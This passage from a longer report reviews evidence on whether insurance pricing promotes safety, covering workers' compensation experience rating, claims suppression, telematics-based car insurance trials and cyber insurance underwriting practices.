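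California's rating bureau, an industry body that administers the state's modifiers, repeated the comparison with later data. *Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared 5,309 newly rated employers with 2,644 unrated ones. In the first year, claims per dollar of payroll fell 17% further among the newly rated employers. The bureau has an interest in finding such an effect, because state law requires the rating plan to give employers adequate incentives to prevent losses.

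That 17% appears among the study's key findings, but it isn't statistically significant. Given the standard error, the data are compatible with anything from a 41% fall to a 17% rise. Most employers near the threshold had no claims during the four years of the study, which left little to measure. The two groups also differed more than they should have under the study's design, since 72% of the unrated employers had no claims, compared with only 56% of the newly rated ones. The result isn't evidence that modifiers fail, but it adds very little to the earlier California evidence.

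Zhang and colleagues found a better result among employers that were already rated. They compared 14,757 employers whose modifier rose from below 1.00 to above it, by an average of 34 percentage points, with about 226,000 employers that had no such rise. Claims in the first group fell by an extra 3% in the first year and an extra 8% by the third, and both differences were statistically significant.

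An employer usually crosses 1.00 because it had an unusually bad year, and the next year would be more normal regardless of its premium. The bureau's researchers therefore measured from the year after the bad one, when most of the return to normal had already happened. This works if the bad luck lasted a single year, but if the employer had a deeper problem that took several years to clear up, some of the later improvement would have happened regardless of the premium.

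By the third year, the share of employers with at least one claim had fallen by 2.8 percentage points among those whose modifiers rose and had increased by 1.9 points among the rest. So about two-fifths of the gap between the groups came from the comparison group getting worse. Modifiers in that group had fallen slightly on average, and some of its employers may have become less careful as their premiums dropped. Zhang and colleagues did not test what happens when a modifier falls. If lower premiums do make employers less careful, the plan's overall effect is smaller than its effect on the employers it penalizes.

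The effect was largest in construction, at 15% by the third year, but much of it may not be due to premiums. Some construction projects are open only to bidders whose modifiers are below a set level, and the risk of losing a contract gives a builder a stronger reason to act than a higher insurance bill does. A modifier of 1.25 or more can also trigger a state safety inspection.

Averaged over three years, the extra fall was about 8% for employers with payrolls between $360,000 and $880,000, 5% for larger employers and 2% for smaller ones. A weak incentive like the bakery's would explain the 2%. The 2% is harder to reconcile with the much larger effect that Neuhauser and colleagues found among newly rated small firms, unless employers notice their first modifier more than later changes to it. The larger employers may have responded less because many already pay a big part of each claim through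 deductibles.

### Fewer injuries or fewer reports

An employer can gain by hiding even a genuine and fairly cheap injury. The employer in NCCI's worked example pays about $82,000 a year before its modifier. Reporting a $5,000 injury that keeps someone off work would raise its modifier by a little over 2% and cost it about $5,500 over three years, so it would save slightly by persuading the worker not to claim and paying the $5,000 itself. NCCI reduces this incentive for injuries that need treatment but no time off by counting only 30% of their cost. Reporting a $5,000 injury of that kind would cost the employer about $1,700.

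Injured Workers Online's *Claims suppression & other harms*, a Canadian advocacy page, alleges that employers tell injured workers to take sick leave, offer whole teams a bonus if nobody reports an accident, and dismiss injured workers on pretexts. It also alleges that some hire agency workers for dangerous jobs so that the injuries count against somebody else. The page is partisan and gives no figures for how common these practices are.

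Research does support the general complaint. The Institute for Work & Health's *Experience rating* page lists a study for British Columbia's compensation board, published in 2020 and 2021, which found that injured workers commonly don't claim. They may have other reasons for not claiming, so this doesn't show that premiums were the cause. The evidence on disputes is more direct. Campolieti and colleagues cite a 1995 study of Ontario by Douglas Hyatt and Boris Kralj, which found that experience-rated employers were more likely than others to appeal against workers' claims. Some of those appeals were presumably justified, but the employers had a financial reason to appeal either way.

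The Institute for Work & Health reported that Ontario firms with more money at stake in injury-based premiums had more denied claims and more claims that reopened after the deadline for charging the cost to the employer. These firms had fewer claims with lost time, but more claims without it and more permanent impairments with no recorded time off work. One would expect this pattern if employers were contesting claims and bringing people back to work quickly, or simply keeping them on the payroll, whereas better safety doesn't readily explain it.

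An employer that offers lighter duties so that an injured worker can return early can help that person recover and keep a job, and NCCI counts this among the plan's purposes. But the premium falls by the same amount if the employer pressures someone to return too soon. The incentive to help also depends on how long the worker will stay employed there. *Do Stronger Employer Responsibilities Enhance Work Accommodation for Sick-Listed Workers?*, a study of a Dutch reform, points out that temporary workers' contracts often end before they have recovered, which leaves the employer with less to gain from helping them return.

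As Mansfield (2012) complained, economists have often left open whether a fall in claims reflects safer workplaces or claim suppression, but they have several ways to investigate.

One way to test whether employers are hiding claims is to look at the average cost of a claim. Cheap injuries are easier to hide than expensive ones, so if employers hide claims, the remaining ones should cost more on average. Neuhauser and colleagues found no change in the average and concluded that California's modifiers had improved safety. This is good evidence against the simple hiding of small claims. It is less convincing if employers were also getting people back to work sooner, because that would lower the average cost and could cancel out the effect of the missing small claims.

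Another test is to look at injuries that are hard to conceal. In the California bureau's study of rising modifiers, claims involving lost time fell by an extra 11% by the third year, more than claims in general. If employers had mainly been hiding minor injuries, lost-time claims should have fallen less. British Columbia's results are more consistent with concealment, since only minor claims fell there. Campolieti and colleagues suspect the scheme's deadline was responsible for this pattern. An injury affected the employer's premium only through costs that arose within 30 months, and less than half the cost of long-term disability benefits had been assessed after three years. An employer could keep more of the cost out of its premium by dragging out an appeal. The deadline might explain why the scheme failed to reduce long-term disability, but it is a weaker explanation for a 33% rise.

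Deaths would be the best test, but the study covers too few to show whether the scheme prevented any. The British Columbia firms had about one death a year for every 18,000 workers. The industry-level estimate is a 13% fall in fatal claims, with a margin of error of roughly 100 percentage points either way.

Researchers can also measure working conditions instead of claims. Lengagne (2016), in *Experience Rating and Work-Related Health and Safety*, compared changes in premiums with indicators of poor working conditions in French industry and construction in 2005. The results were consistent with premiums improving conditions and reducing injuries. The study is valuable because employers can't improve this measure by persuading workers not to claim. But it used data by sector for a single year, and sectors differ in many ways besides their premiums. Lengagne is also cautious and calls for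 more research on how firms respond.

Reviewers have become more favorable toward experience rating. In a 1995 review quoted by Campolieti and colleagues, the reviewers could not conclude that premiums gave employers effective incentives to reduce hazards. By 2012, Tompa, Cullen and McLeod had found moderate evidence, from seven studies, that stronger experience rating is associated with fewer and less severe injuries (*Update on a systematic literature review on the effectiveness of experience rating*). Some of this is probably real prevention, given the California results on lost-time claims and average costs. For employers that face a noticeable penalty, a reasonable guess is that claims fall by 5% to 10% and actual injuries fall by less.

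Even a fall of that size is only an improvement over flat premiums. None of these studies compares insured employers with employers that pay for all their own injuries, so they don't settle the objection that insurers are only undoing harm that insurance caused. Large employers that insure themselves would make a useful comparison group. Seabury (2012) planned to use them to study how quickly injured workers return to their jobs, rather than how many workers get injured.

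### Diseases that develop slowly

Modifiers work worst for diseases that take years to appear. Suppose a factory exposes its workers to a solvent in 2020 and one of them develops cancer in 2045. Under NCCI's timetable, the 2020 policy counts toward the modifiers for 2022, 2023 and 2024 and then drops out, so if the insurer assigns the claim to the year of exposure, it never affects a modifier. If the insurer instead assigns it to the year of diagnosis, the premium rises in about 2047. By then, the managers who chose the solvent have probably retired and the factory may have closed.

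The factory therefore has almost no premium incentive to replace the solvent. Even if it could count on saving $100,000 in 2047, that saving would be worth only about $27,000 in 2020 at an interest rate of 5%. The firm would also have to believe that it would still exist in 2047 and that a doctor would attribute the cancer to the solvent rather than to smoking or chance.

Back injuries and other strains are a milder version of the same problem, because they often build up gradually and it is hard to prove that work caused them. Campolieti and colleagues put such injuries at 40% to 50% of claims and among those employers are most likely to dispute. So when musculoskeletal claims fell in Ontario after 2004, employers may have redesigned jobs to reduce strain, or they may have contested more claims.

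The studies can't show whether premiums reduce diseases that develop slowly, because none followed firms for longer than about ten years. British Columbia also counted a death in the year it accepted the claim, so a fatal disease could enter the data long after the exposure that caused it. An insurer that wanted to reward the factory for replacing its solvent in 2020 would have to base the discount on workers' measured exposure, without waiting for anyone to fall ill.

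## Car insurance: premiums based on monitored driving

Car insurers can reward careful driving by basing part of the premium on how a customer drives, which they record with a small device plugged into the car or an app on the driver's phone. The industry calls this telematics or usage-based insurance. *A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving* (Ebert, McDonald et al., 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that nearly one in five US drivers had enrolled, twice the share six years earlier.

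### Pricing by crashes and traffic offenses

Before monitoring, a car insurer could judge how someone drove only from past crashes and traffic offenses. At the large US insurer that Jin and Vasserman (2021) studied in *Buying Data from Consumers*, a recent claim raised a customer's premium by 10% to 50% at renewal. The incentive to drive safely was still small, because the average customer paid about $760 a year for liability cover and had a liability claim only once in ten years. A 30% surcharge would add $228 a year, so a driver who cut the yearly chance of a claim from 10% to 7% would save, on average, about $7 for each year the surcharge would have lasted.

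France uses a national formula to adjust car insurance premiums for claims. Each claim-free year lowers the premium by 5% and each at-fault crash raises it by 25%, but the premium must stay between 0.5 and 3.5 times the standard rate. Because the increases multiply, each crash makes the next one more expensive, so drivers who respond to the premium should become more careful after a crash. *Moral Hazard and Dynamic Insurance Data* (Abbring, Chiappori and Pinquet, 2003) found no sign of this. Dionne, Michaud and Dahchour (2013) did find a response in other French data, but only among drivers with less than 15 years of experience.

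Traffic offenses are more common than crashes, so they give an insurer more information about how someone drives. In 1992 Quebec's public insurer, which covers injuries on the province's roads, began charging drivers more if they had demerit points for offenses. Dionne, Pinquet and colleagues (2011), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving*, estimated that the change reduced offenses by 15%. That is a better result than the French one, although the police never see most bad driving.

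### How a monitoring program works

Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2017) describe one US insurer's program in *Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking*. A new customer who agrees to take part gets up to 10% off immediately and a device to plug into the car. The device beeps whenever the driver brakes hard, and the driver can check a daily score in an app. After 75 days the insurer adjusts the discount based on the scores. The driver can then return the device and keep a discount based on the driving so far, or continue for up to 26 weeks. The final discount averages 12%, can reach 25%, and lasts as long as the customer stays with the insurer.

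This insurer never charges participants extra for driving badly, but others do. At several big US insurers, the largest discounts range from 20% to 50% and the largest surcharges from 5% to 20%, according to an earlier version of the other paper (Jin and Vasserman, 2019).

Drivers know roughly what counts toward the score but not the formula. Soleymanian and colleagues found that hard braking and miles driven accounted for about 60% of the variation in daily scores. The insurer in Jin and Vasserman's study also counted speed and driving at night. Phone apps can also detect when a driver is holding the phone.

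Soleymanian's participants paid about $112 a month before discounts, so a 12% discount was worth about $160 a year. The incentive to drive better was smaller, because it depends on how much the discount varies with the driving score. The standard deviation of the final discount was 5 percentage points, or about $70 a year. That isn't much money, but it is far more than the few dollars a driver could expect to save by avoiding a crash surcharge.

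Driving suits this kind of pricing unusually well. The average participant braked hard several times a day, so the insurer learns much more from a few months of braking data than from a few years of claims. The insurer can also check whether the score predicts claims, because it has a great many customers and one driver's crash rarely makes another's more likely. At the insurer Jin and Vasserman studied, drivers whose scores were one standard deviation worse than average had 29% more claims in the six months after monitoring ended. Drivers also get feedback within seconds, and braking more gently takes almost no effort.

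### Separating safer drivers from safer driving

Jin and Vasserman had records of more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016, when the insurer introduced monitoring. They measured safety only by claims for harm to other people. A driver can't easily hide a crash from the insurer when somebody else wants compensation, so concealment is less of a problem here than in workers' compensation.

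The insurer offered monitoring only to new customers and only once, usually during their first six months. In that period, monitored drivers had about 14 fewer claims per 1,000 than unmonitored drivers with similar characteristics and records.

To find out how much of that gap came from safer drivers signing up, Jin and Vasserman compared each monitored driver's claims during and after monitoring, and subtracted the change among unmonitored drivers over the same period. Extra care taken to earn a discount should disappear once the device is gone, while a difference between safe and unsafe drivers should remain. About nine of the 14 claims returned when monitoring ended, which implies that 64% of the gap came from people driving more carefully and the rest from safer drivers signing up.

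The drop of nine claims is a 23% reduction. Drivers had the device for only 142 days on average, so Jin and Vasserman estimate that a full six months of monitoring would reduce claims by about 30%. They found no further change in the gap between the two groups in later periods, which makes it less likely that something other than monitoring was causing the groups to diverge.

The study has no claims from before these customers joined, so the 30% figure compares people's driving under monitoring with their own driving afterward. If some drivers picked up lasting good habits, part of the remaining five-claim gap is also due to monitoring, and the insurer attracted fewer naturally safe drivers than it seems. Jin and Vasserman couldn't tell whether drivers were responding to the money or to being watched. They expect the effect to be smaller among people who declined monitoring, since some may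 have declined because they couldn't easily change how they drive.

Only 10% to 20% of new customers completed the program. If 15% did, the nine avoided claims per 1,000 monitored drivers would lower claims among all new customers by about 3%, and only for six months.

The return to worse driving is what one would expect from the pricing. Once the insurer had fixed the discount, customers kept it however they drove, so careful driving earned them only a lower chance of a claim surcharge. An insurer that continued to monitor driving and adjust the premium would give them a reason to stay careful, but the program that produced these data did neither.

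### Which habits change

About 30% of the 135,540 new customers in Soleymanian and colleagues' data enrolled in monitoring. Enrolled drivers' scores rose for 11 weeks, then held steady until the device was removed. More than half of the improvement came by the second week. Hard braking fell for about six weeks, then leveled off, and by the end of the program it was 21% less frequent than in the first week. *Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking* (2019), the published version of the study, also reports the 21% drop.

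These drivers had no comparison group, and the device was already beeping at them in the first week, so the starting point wasn't their normal driving. Soleymanian and colleagues did examine the role of money by comparing states with different insurance rules. Some states have no-fault insurance, in which each driver's own insurer pays for injuries whoever caused the crash. Premiums were 28% higher in those states, so the same percentage discount saved drivers more money. Scores rose by 5.7 points there and by 4.6 elsewhere, which suggests that drivers respond to the size of the saving, unless roads or drivers in no-fault states differ in some other way that affects scores.

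Participants did not drive fewer miles, even though mileage counted toward the score. They could brake more gently just by paying attention, whereas driving less would have meant giving up trips or finding another way to travel.

Per-mile insurance gives a much more direct reason to drive less. If a driver who now pays $760 a year for 10,000 miles paid 7.6 cents a mile instead, skipping a 20-mile trip would save $1.52. In Shavell's terms, it changes activity (how much people drive) but not care (how carefully they drive). Soleymanian and colleagues cite Edlin (2003) and Parry (2005), who expected annual mileage to fall by about 10%. If each remaining mile were as dangerous as before, crashes would fall by roughly the same share. They also cite a Brookings estimate that 63.5% of insured households would save an average of $496 a year, because people who drive a lot currently pay too little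 per mile.

### Trials of money and feedback

Drivers in a monitoring program get both a financial incentive and information about their driving. In *Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving* (2024), Delgado, Ebert and colleagues tested the two separately with 2,020 customers of Progressive, a large US insurer whose staff were among the researchers. Progressive's app measured how long drivers held their phones, but at the time this didn't affect their premiums.

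The researchers randomly assigned drivers to a control group or one of five offers for seven weeks. The feedback was a weekly message comparing a driver's phone use with that of similar customers. Drivers on the weekly payment plans also got warnings that they would lose money if they used their phones too much.

| Offer | Change in handheld phone use compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Weekly feedback, no money | 22 seconds less per hour (not significant) |
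| Up to $50 at the end, no feedback | 18 seconds less per hour (not significant) |
| Weekly feedback and up to $50 at the end | 38 seconds less per hour |
| Weekly feedback and up to $50 in weekly payments | 56 seconds less per hour |
| Weekly feedback and up to $100 in weekly payments | 42 seconds less per hour |

Delgado and colleagues conclude that neither feedback nor a delayed payment changes behavior by itself, but the results fit at least as well with each having a small effect that the trial couldn't detect. The separate effects of feedback and money add up to 40 seconds, almost exactly the reduction among drivers who got both. The researchers had planned for enough drivers to detect a reduction of 72 seconds. Doubling the money didn't produce a larger effect, which counts against the view that only the size of the discount matters.

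By the time of a second trial with Progressive customers, in 2021, the insurer counted phone use when setting premiums, and a typical participant could save up to about $61 on the policy by cutting it. Participants still held their phones for more than six minutes per hour of driving, though the researchers had excluded drivers who averaged less than two. Ebert, Xiong and colleagues describe the results in *Comparative Effectiveness of Alternative Smartphone-Based Nudges to Reduce Cellphone Use While Driving*, a report for the Federal Highway Administration.

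A free phone mount had no significant effect on phone use while driving, even with a pledge and tips on breaking the habit. Adding weekly goals, points and a leaderboard reduced phone use by 14% compared with a group that received only safety information. Adding prize money averaging about $11 a person brought the reduction to 25%, but the extra reduction was not statistically significant. *To get drivers to put down their phones, make it a game* (Otto, 2024) reports a slightly larger reduction of up to 28% from the published version of the study.

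A saving of up to $61 had apparently had little effect on these drivers, but a game with much smaller prizes changed their behavior. The most likely reason is that the game reminded them every week, whereas an insurance discount arrives months later and few drivers think about it when their phone buzzes.

Ebert, McDonald and colleagues ran the largest recent trial of ordinary driving habits, for a foundation partly funded by motoring clubs and their affiliated insurers. They recruited 1,449 drivers through social media and recorded them with an app for 12 weeks. One group received no feedback or money. The others received weekly feedback and could earn up to $100 for driving safely, which is close to what insurers offer, and two of these groups also worked toward weekly goals. Compared with the group that received neither feedback nor money, they spent 11% to 13% less time speeding, braked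 hard 16% to 21% less often and accelerated sharply 16% to 25% less often. Because the app recorded everyone, these differences can't be explained just by drivers knowing they were being watched, a possibility that Jin and Vasserman couldn't rule out.

Phone use didn't change in this trial, and the design doesn't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. The trial also doesn't show whether anyone avoided a crash. Over 18 weeks, about 5% of drivers in the control group reported a crash, compared with 4.8% to 5.9% in the other groups, and the numbers are too small to show even a fairly large effect.

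Kontaxi, Sideris and colleagues (2025), in *Incentive-Based Telematics and Driver Safety*, followed 86 drivers who used a Greek company's app, first with feedback and then with rewards. The rewards always came second, so their effect is hard to separate from that of time and practice. In Australia's *FEEDBACK trial*, which has a more useful design, researchers randomly assign drivers aged 18 to 20 to receive either both feedback and money or neither, and then count crashes.

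### Whether the improvement lasts

The evidence on whether improvements fade seems contradictory. Drivers in Jin and Vasserman's study went back to having more claims, and the reductions in Delgado's trial disappeared after the payments stopped. But in the second phone trial the reduction continued after the game ended, and in the 2025 trial most of the improvements remained six weeks after the feedback ended.

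The difference may come partly from what drivers still had at stake. In the second phone trial, the premium still depended on phone use after the game ended, whereas in Delgado's it never had. Drivers in the 2025 trial could earn no more money, but the app was still recording them, while Jin and Vasserman's drivers were no longer using their devices. Six weeks is also a short time. For now, it is safest to assume that an insurer has to keep monitoring drivers to keep the benefit.

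### Who agrees to monitoring

Many drivers don't want an insurer to watch them. Jin and Vasserman estimate from customers' choices that the average driver would give up $93 to avoid monitoring. That figure reflects the effort of driving carefully and the bother of signing up, as well as the loss of privacy. In Soleymanian and colleagues' data, 15% of participants quit in weeks 11 and 12, just after they could first leave with a permanent discount.

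In theory, enrollment could keep growing, because once the safest drivers accept monitoring, the insurer has reason to charge everyone else more, which pushes the next-safest drivers to accept it too. Jin and Vasserman find that competition largely prevents this, since unmonitored drivers who face a higher price can switch to a rival. In their 2019 model, the insurer's most profitable strategy is to raise premiums for unmonitored drivers by only 2.7% and increase the average sign-up discount from 5% to about 22%. If the insurer had to share its monitoring data with rivals, it would profit less from the data, offer smaller sign-up discounts and monitor fewer drivers in the same model.

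Voluntary monitoring also tends to miss the drivers who most need to change. Jin and Vasserman estimate that riskier drivers dislike monitoring more and would expect smaller discounts from it. Some drivers who sign up may not change their driving either. In Delgado's trial, the quarter of drivers who used their phones most showed no reduction in phone use under any of the offers, although the researchers treat that result as exploratory.

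## Cyber insurance: pricing security practices and losses that strike many clients at once

Cyber insurance pays for losses from attacks on a firm's computers and from some accidental failures. It covers the client's own costs, such as investigators, data recovery and lost business, and claims from people whose data the client lost. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience through Insurance* (Mauro and Grossman, 2025), an Institute for Security and Technology report funded by the cyber insurer Coalition, starts its history of cyber insurance with a policy that AIG issued in 1997. By 2024, clients worldwide were paying an estimated $15.5 billion a year in premiums. About 80% of companies with revenue above $10 billion had a policy, compared with 10% of those with revenue below $100 million.

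From the start, insurers tried to reward good security. AIG's first policy cost $2,500 a year, or $1,875 for a website that had passed a security audit. Another underwriter charged 5% to 15% more to clients that ran Microsoft's Windows NT. In 2001 the security expert Bruce Schneier predicted that a firm's premium would come to depend on which brand of firewall it bought.

Cyber insurers mostly haven't tied premiums to their clients' security practices. A car insurer can count how often a customer brakes hard, and the causes of crashes change slowly, but a cyber insurer mostly can't see the network it is insuring, and attackers change their methods. One software flaw could also hit thousands of its clients on the same day.

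### What insurers ask and what they can observe

*Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) draws on 235 sets of documents that insurers filed with state regulators in New York, Pennsylvania and California between 2007 and 2017. The documents included 34 different questionnaires, with a median of 26 questions. Insurers asked in detail about data, such as how many payment cards a firm processed and whether it held medical records. They asked much less about the firm's computers and network, and only one asked about its security budget. They often asked whether a firm had a security policy, but rarely what the policy said.

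A firm's truthful answer to an insurer's question about its security can still mislead the insurer. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, give the example of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. A firm can say that it uses this precaution but have forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts, and an attacker may need only one of those accounts.

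Larger clients sometimes skip the form. For *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, Woods and Moore interviewed nine underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market, who described calls on which several insurers questioned a client at once and some questions went unanswered. One underwriter said a firm could buy insurance without naming the suppliers it depended on. Mauro and Grossman cite interviews that MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan conducted as part of a project by the University of Kent and the British defense think tank RUSI. According to these interviews, some large corporations faced site visits and hardware inspections, while a small firm might answer only four questions.

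Insurers can also scan a client from outside. Software checks the client's internet-facing systems for known flaws, open entry points and signs of infection, and a specialist company turns the results into a score. The insurer can repeat the scan at any time and doesn't have to trust the client's answers. But a scan doesn't show whether the client has working backups or how far an intruder could get once inside. It can also miss a supplier with poor security, or wrongly flag a decoy computer that the client set up to trap attackers.

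Insurers have been slow to rely on these scores. Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen studied policies that a large US broker sold between 2019 and 2022, and summarized the study in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), a report from the insurers' own research association. Ning found that firms' self-assessments predicted which applicants obtained coverage but outside scores didn't, even though earlier research had found outside scores useful for predicting incidents. Insurers had some reason for caution. The scores were mostly available to large insurers, and scoring companies sometimes revised them after an incident, which made them look more accurate than they had been.

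### How much the premium depends on security

Romanosky and colleagues found 69 pricing formulas in the filings. Nineteen were flat rates, four of which used broad hazard groups. Eleven varied with factors such as the client's size, industry and past claims, but not with its security. The other 39 (57%) also adjusted the price for security practices. Mauro and Grossman give a lower share, 35% of 96 formulas, apparently from an earlier version of the same study.

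One insurer calculated its flat rate by assuming a 0.2% chance of a computer attack costing $49,800, an expected loss of about $100. After adding expenses and profit, it charged every small business $153, however careful the business was.

The slide presentation *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* reproduces sample tables for the more elaborate premium formulas. Base premiums for $1 million of coverage run from $5,000 to $45,000, depending on the client's assets. A hospital group with $200 million in assets would start at $7,000, and a surcharge for its industry would raise that to $8,400. An accounting firm of the same size would pay $5,950.

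The insurer then asks whether the client has a written security policy and reviews it every year. Under the sample adjustments, a hospital that answers yes to both could pay as little as $6,720, and one that answers no to both as much as $10,080. The $3,360 difference is large for such a premium, but a hospital could save that much by writing a document and rereading it every year. The full formula had other security factors, but any based on similar questions would have the same weakness.

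Insurers admitted to regulators how little they knew. One said it had received no cyber claims in three years. Another used the loss trend from fiduciary liability insurance, which covers people who manage money for others, because the policies had similar limits. Several copied competitors' prices. A price set this way may be high enough to keep the insurer solvent, but it is a poor measure of what a particular precaution is worth.

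Mauro and Grossman describe the 2015 testimony of a small company's chief executive to a US Senate subcommittee. She said her firm had adopted the federal government's cybersecurity framework since buying its policy, but the renewal form had no place to report this. The premium rose by 12% because the firm's revenue had grown.

Ning found much the same in newer data. Security scores made no meaningful difference to premiums, and insurers controlled their exposure mainly by capping coverage, especially for large firms. Schwarcz and Wolff likewise say that most insurers base premiums on a client's revenue and industry. However, neither the filings nor Ning's data show how every insurer sets prices today, because the filings stop in 2017 and leave out policies sold under lighter state regulation, and Ning's data cover only one broker.

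Even an accurate discount might be too small to change a firm's behavior. Woods and Moore found that most security measures cost far more than they save in premiums. The underwriters they interviewed set premiums from a general impression of a firm's security and couldn't say what any single measure was worth. In Pain and Romanosky's example, a $10,000 saving on a policy with a $100,000 limit won't persuade a firm to spend $100,000 on security. The firm might still spend the money, but to prevent losses the policy doesn't cover rather than to get the discount.

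Brokers weaken the incentive further. They usually earn a percentage of the premium, so they gain little by negotiating a cheaper policy with stricter duties. They also steer clients toward insurers with the easiest applications. An insurer with a demanding application can therefore lose careful clients as well as careless ones.

### Attackers who change their methods

Unlike fires, attackers look for the firms that are easiest to break into, so an insurer's past claims may involve methods that attackers have since abandoned. Böhme, Laube and Riek (2019), in *A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis*, add that firms replace software quickly, which leaves insurers less time to collect data on any one system.

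Ransomware attackers encrypt a firm's files and demand payment to unlock them, so they can profit from a firm that holds no valuable customer data, as long as it can't work without its computers. But insurers had built their questionnaires around stolen data. Mauro and Grossman report an average US loss ratio of 41% in 2015 and 67% in 2020, with individual insurers ranging from 25% to 114%. The 2020 average was slightly below the 70% for property and casualty insurance as a whole, but the cyber ratio had risen much faster.

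In a survey cited in the US Government Accountability Office's *Cyber Insurance*, brokers reported that prices rose by 10% to 30% for more than half of their clients in late 2020. Insurers also lowered coverage limits for health care and education. These changes may have restored insurers' profits, but a hospital couldn't tell from them which precaution would lower its premium.

Some insurers now try to keep up with new threats by warning clients during the year. Coalition runs decoy computers to detect new methods of attack, then alerts clients whose systems look vulnerable. Of the ransomware claims it studied from 2024, 45% began with the private network connections employees use to work remotely, and 18% with software for controlling a computer from a distance. When insurers learned of a dangerous flaw in Citrix software in March 2024, they told clients how to fix it, whereas a discount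 could not have rewarded the fix until the next renewal.

An insurer's warning helps only if the client acts on it. In a survey cited by Pain and Romanosky, 32.5% of respondents didn't know that their policies included free risk management services. Some firms also fear that an insurer will use what it learns about them to raise their premium, much as drivers may distrust a monitoring device.

AI may make the data outdated even faster. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a state-sponsored group had used its coding tool to attack several targets with little human involvement. Pain and Romanosky expect AI to help unskilled criminals write malicious software and search many firms for weaknesses. If attacks take less effort, small firms that were not worth attacking before will become targets, and their clean records will make them look safer than they are.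 Defenders also use AI to find flaws and respond to intrusions, so insurers can't assume that claims will rise.

*Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (Massacci, Swierzbinski and Williams, 2017) presents a mathematical model in which people take up cybercrime when it is profitable and leave when firms become harder to attack. One firm's spending on security therefore protects others by making cybercrime less profitable. The model predicts that insurance reduces total spending on security, even when insurers price risk accurately, and so attracts more attackers. This result depends on assumptions such as fully informed firms and insurers, but insurers could miss this harm if they checked only whether each premium matched the client's risk.

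### Whether insured firms became more secure

There is little direct evidence that cyber insurance improves security. *Cyber Security Incentives and the Role of Cyber Insurance*, Sullivan and Nurse's 2020 literature review for the RUSI and Kent project, found that the case that it does so was largely theoretical. Woods and Moore found no evidence that discounts improved security. They were more impressed by the help that insurers arrange after an attack, which all nine underwriters thought reduced losses. That help may well reduce harm, but it doesn't make a break-in less likely.

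Policies also placed few duties on clients once coverage began. One insurer refused to pay Cottage Health System because Cottage had left factory settings in place and used software that no longer received security updates. Many people in the industry thought Cottage should have negotiated the terms that let the insurer refuse out of its contract. Mauro and Grossman similarly conclude that insurers have mostly helped clients deal with incidents and have done much less to prevent them. Schwarcz and Wolff, the harshest of these critics, think cyber insurance does little to strengthen security.

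Surveys by Delinea and Sophos, which both sell security products, suggest the opposite. In Delinea's survey, about 96% of firms had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. In Sophos's, 76% had invested more in their defenses to apply for insurance. But some of the firms would have spent the money anyway, and the surveys count purchases, which don't always prevent attacks.

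Ning found no sign, in either their security scores or their incidents, that firms became riskier after buying insurance. This is useful evidence against moral hazard and, for individual clients, against the prediction of Massacci and colleagues, but it doesn't show that insurance made any firm safer.

The spread of multi-factor authentication is the best evidence that insurers can improve security practices. In the filings up to 2017, insurers asked about it less often than about antivirus software or firewalls. After the ransomware losses of 2019 and 2020, insurers had fewer rivals willing to undercut them, so they could demand more of clients. Insurers and businesses told RUSI researchers that questionnaires had become longer and more technical since early 2021. Multi-factor authentication became a common condition of coverage, and Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become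 AI Safety Champions* attributes its adoption as an industry standard to insurers' worries.

Making a security practice a condition of coverage can succeed where a discount fails because the client has more to lose. Suppose a firm pays a $25,000 premium and would have to spend $20,000 to introduce multi-factor authentication. A 10% discount would take eight years to cover that cost. But if every insurer refuses to cover the firm without multi-factor authentication, the firm loses its policy and perhaps customers too. Pain and Romanosky note that some companies buy cyber insurance simply because their contracts require it. A firm that needed insurance to keep a $500,000 contract could easily justify spending the $20,000.

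The insurer also needs to know much less to set such a condition. It only has to be confident that nearly every client should take the precaution, without calculating whether doing so cuts expected losses by 20% or 40%. The Identity Theft Resource Center, a US nonprofit, judged that multi-factor authentication could have prevented four of the six largest data breaches of 2024. That estimate is less reliable than a comparison of similar firms with and without multi-factor authentication, but it suggests that insurers chose a sensible requirement.

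Competition could still weaken the requirement. In 2025 Mauro and Grossman expected insurers to put market share ahead of enforcing security standards. A year later, Pain and Romanosky's report described a case in which the insurer Allianz had refused to cover an airport, partly because the airport lacked multi-factor authentication for remote access. So at least some insurers were still enforcing the requirement.

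None of these studies separates insurers' influence from other reasons firms adopted multi-factor authentication, such as their own alarm about ransomware. Insurers probably sped up its adoption, given the timing, but nobody has measured by how much. Any effect they had came mainly from refusing coverage, so it is weak evidence that premium differences improve security.

### Security that protects other clients

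In theory, an insurer could do better than an uninsured market because attackers can use one firm to reach another. In 2013, attackers got into the US retailer Target through a weakness at one of its suppliers, which had no reason to count Target's losses when deciding how much to spend on security.

Böhme and colleagues model this with two connected firms. In their example, converted here to dollars, each firm can spend $1 million on security and face a 50% chance of a break-in, or spend $2 million and face a 25% chance. A break-in costs each affected firm $4 million. In the worst case, it always spreads to the other firm.

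| Spending by this firm | Spending by the other firm | This firm's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million | $4.00 million |
| $2 million | $1 million | $4.50 million |
| $1 million | $2 million | $3.50 million |
| $2 million | $2 million | $3.75 million |

Each firm does better by spending $1 million, whatever the other does, so each ends up paying $4 million in total. If both spent more, each would pay only $3.75 million.

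An insurer that fully covered both firms could solve the problem. If both spent the extra $1 million, the insurer's expected claims would fall from $6 million to $3.5 million, so it could take $1.25 million off each premium, and both firms would accept. An insurer that covered only one firm would save $500,000 if that firm alone spent more, too little to pay for the precaution. As with tracking devices in cars, the insurer needs a large share of the market to receive the wider benefit.

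There is little sign that insurers do this. None of the underwriters who spoke to Woods and Moore mentioned it, and Pain and Romanosky say that contracts designed for this purpose have not yet been used commercially.

### Why correlated losses cost more to insure

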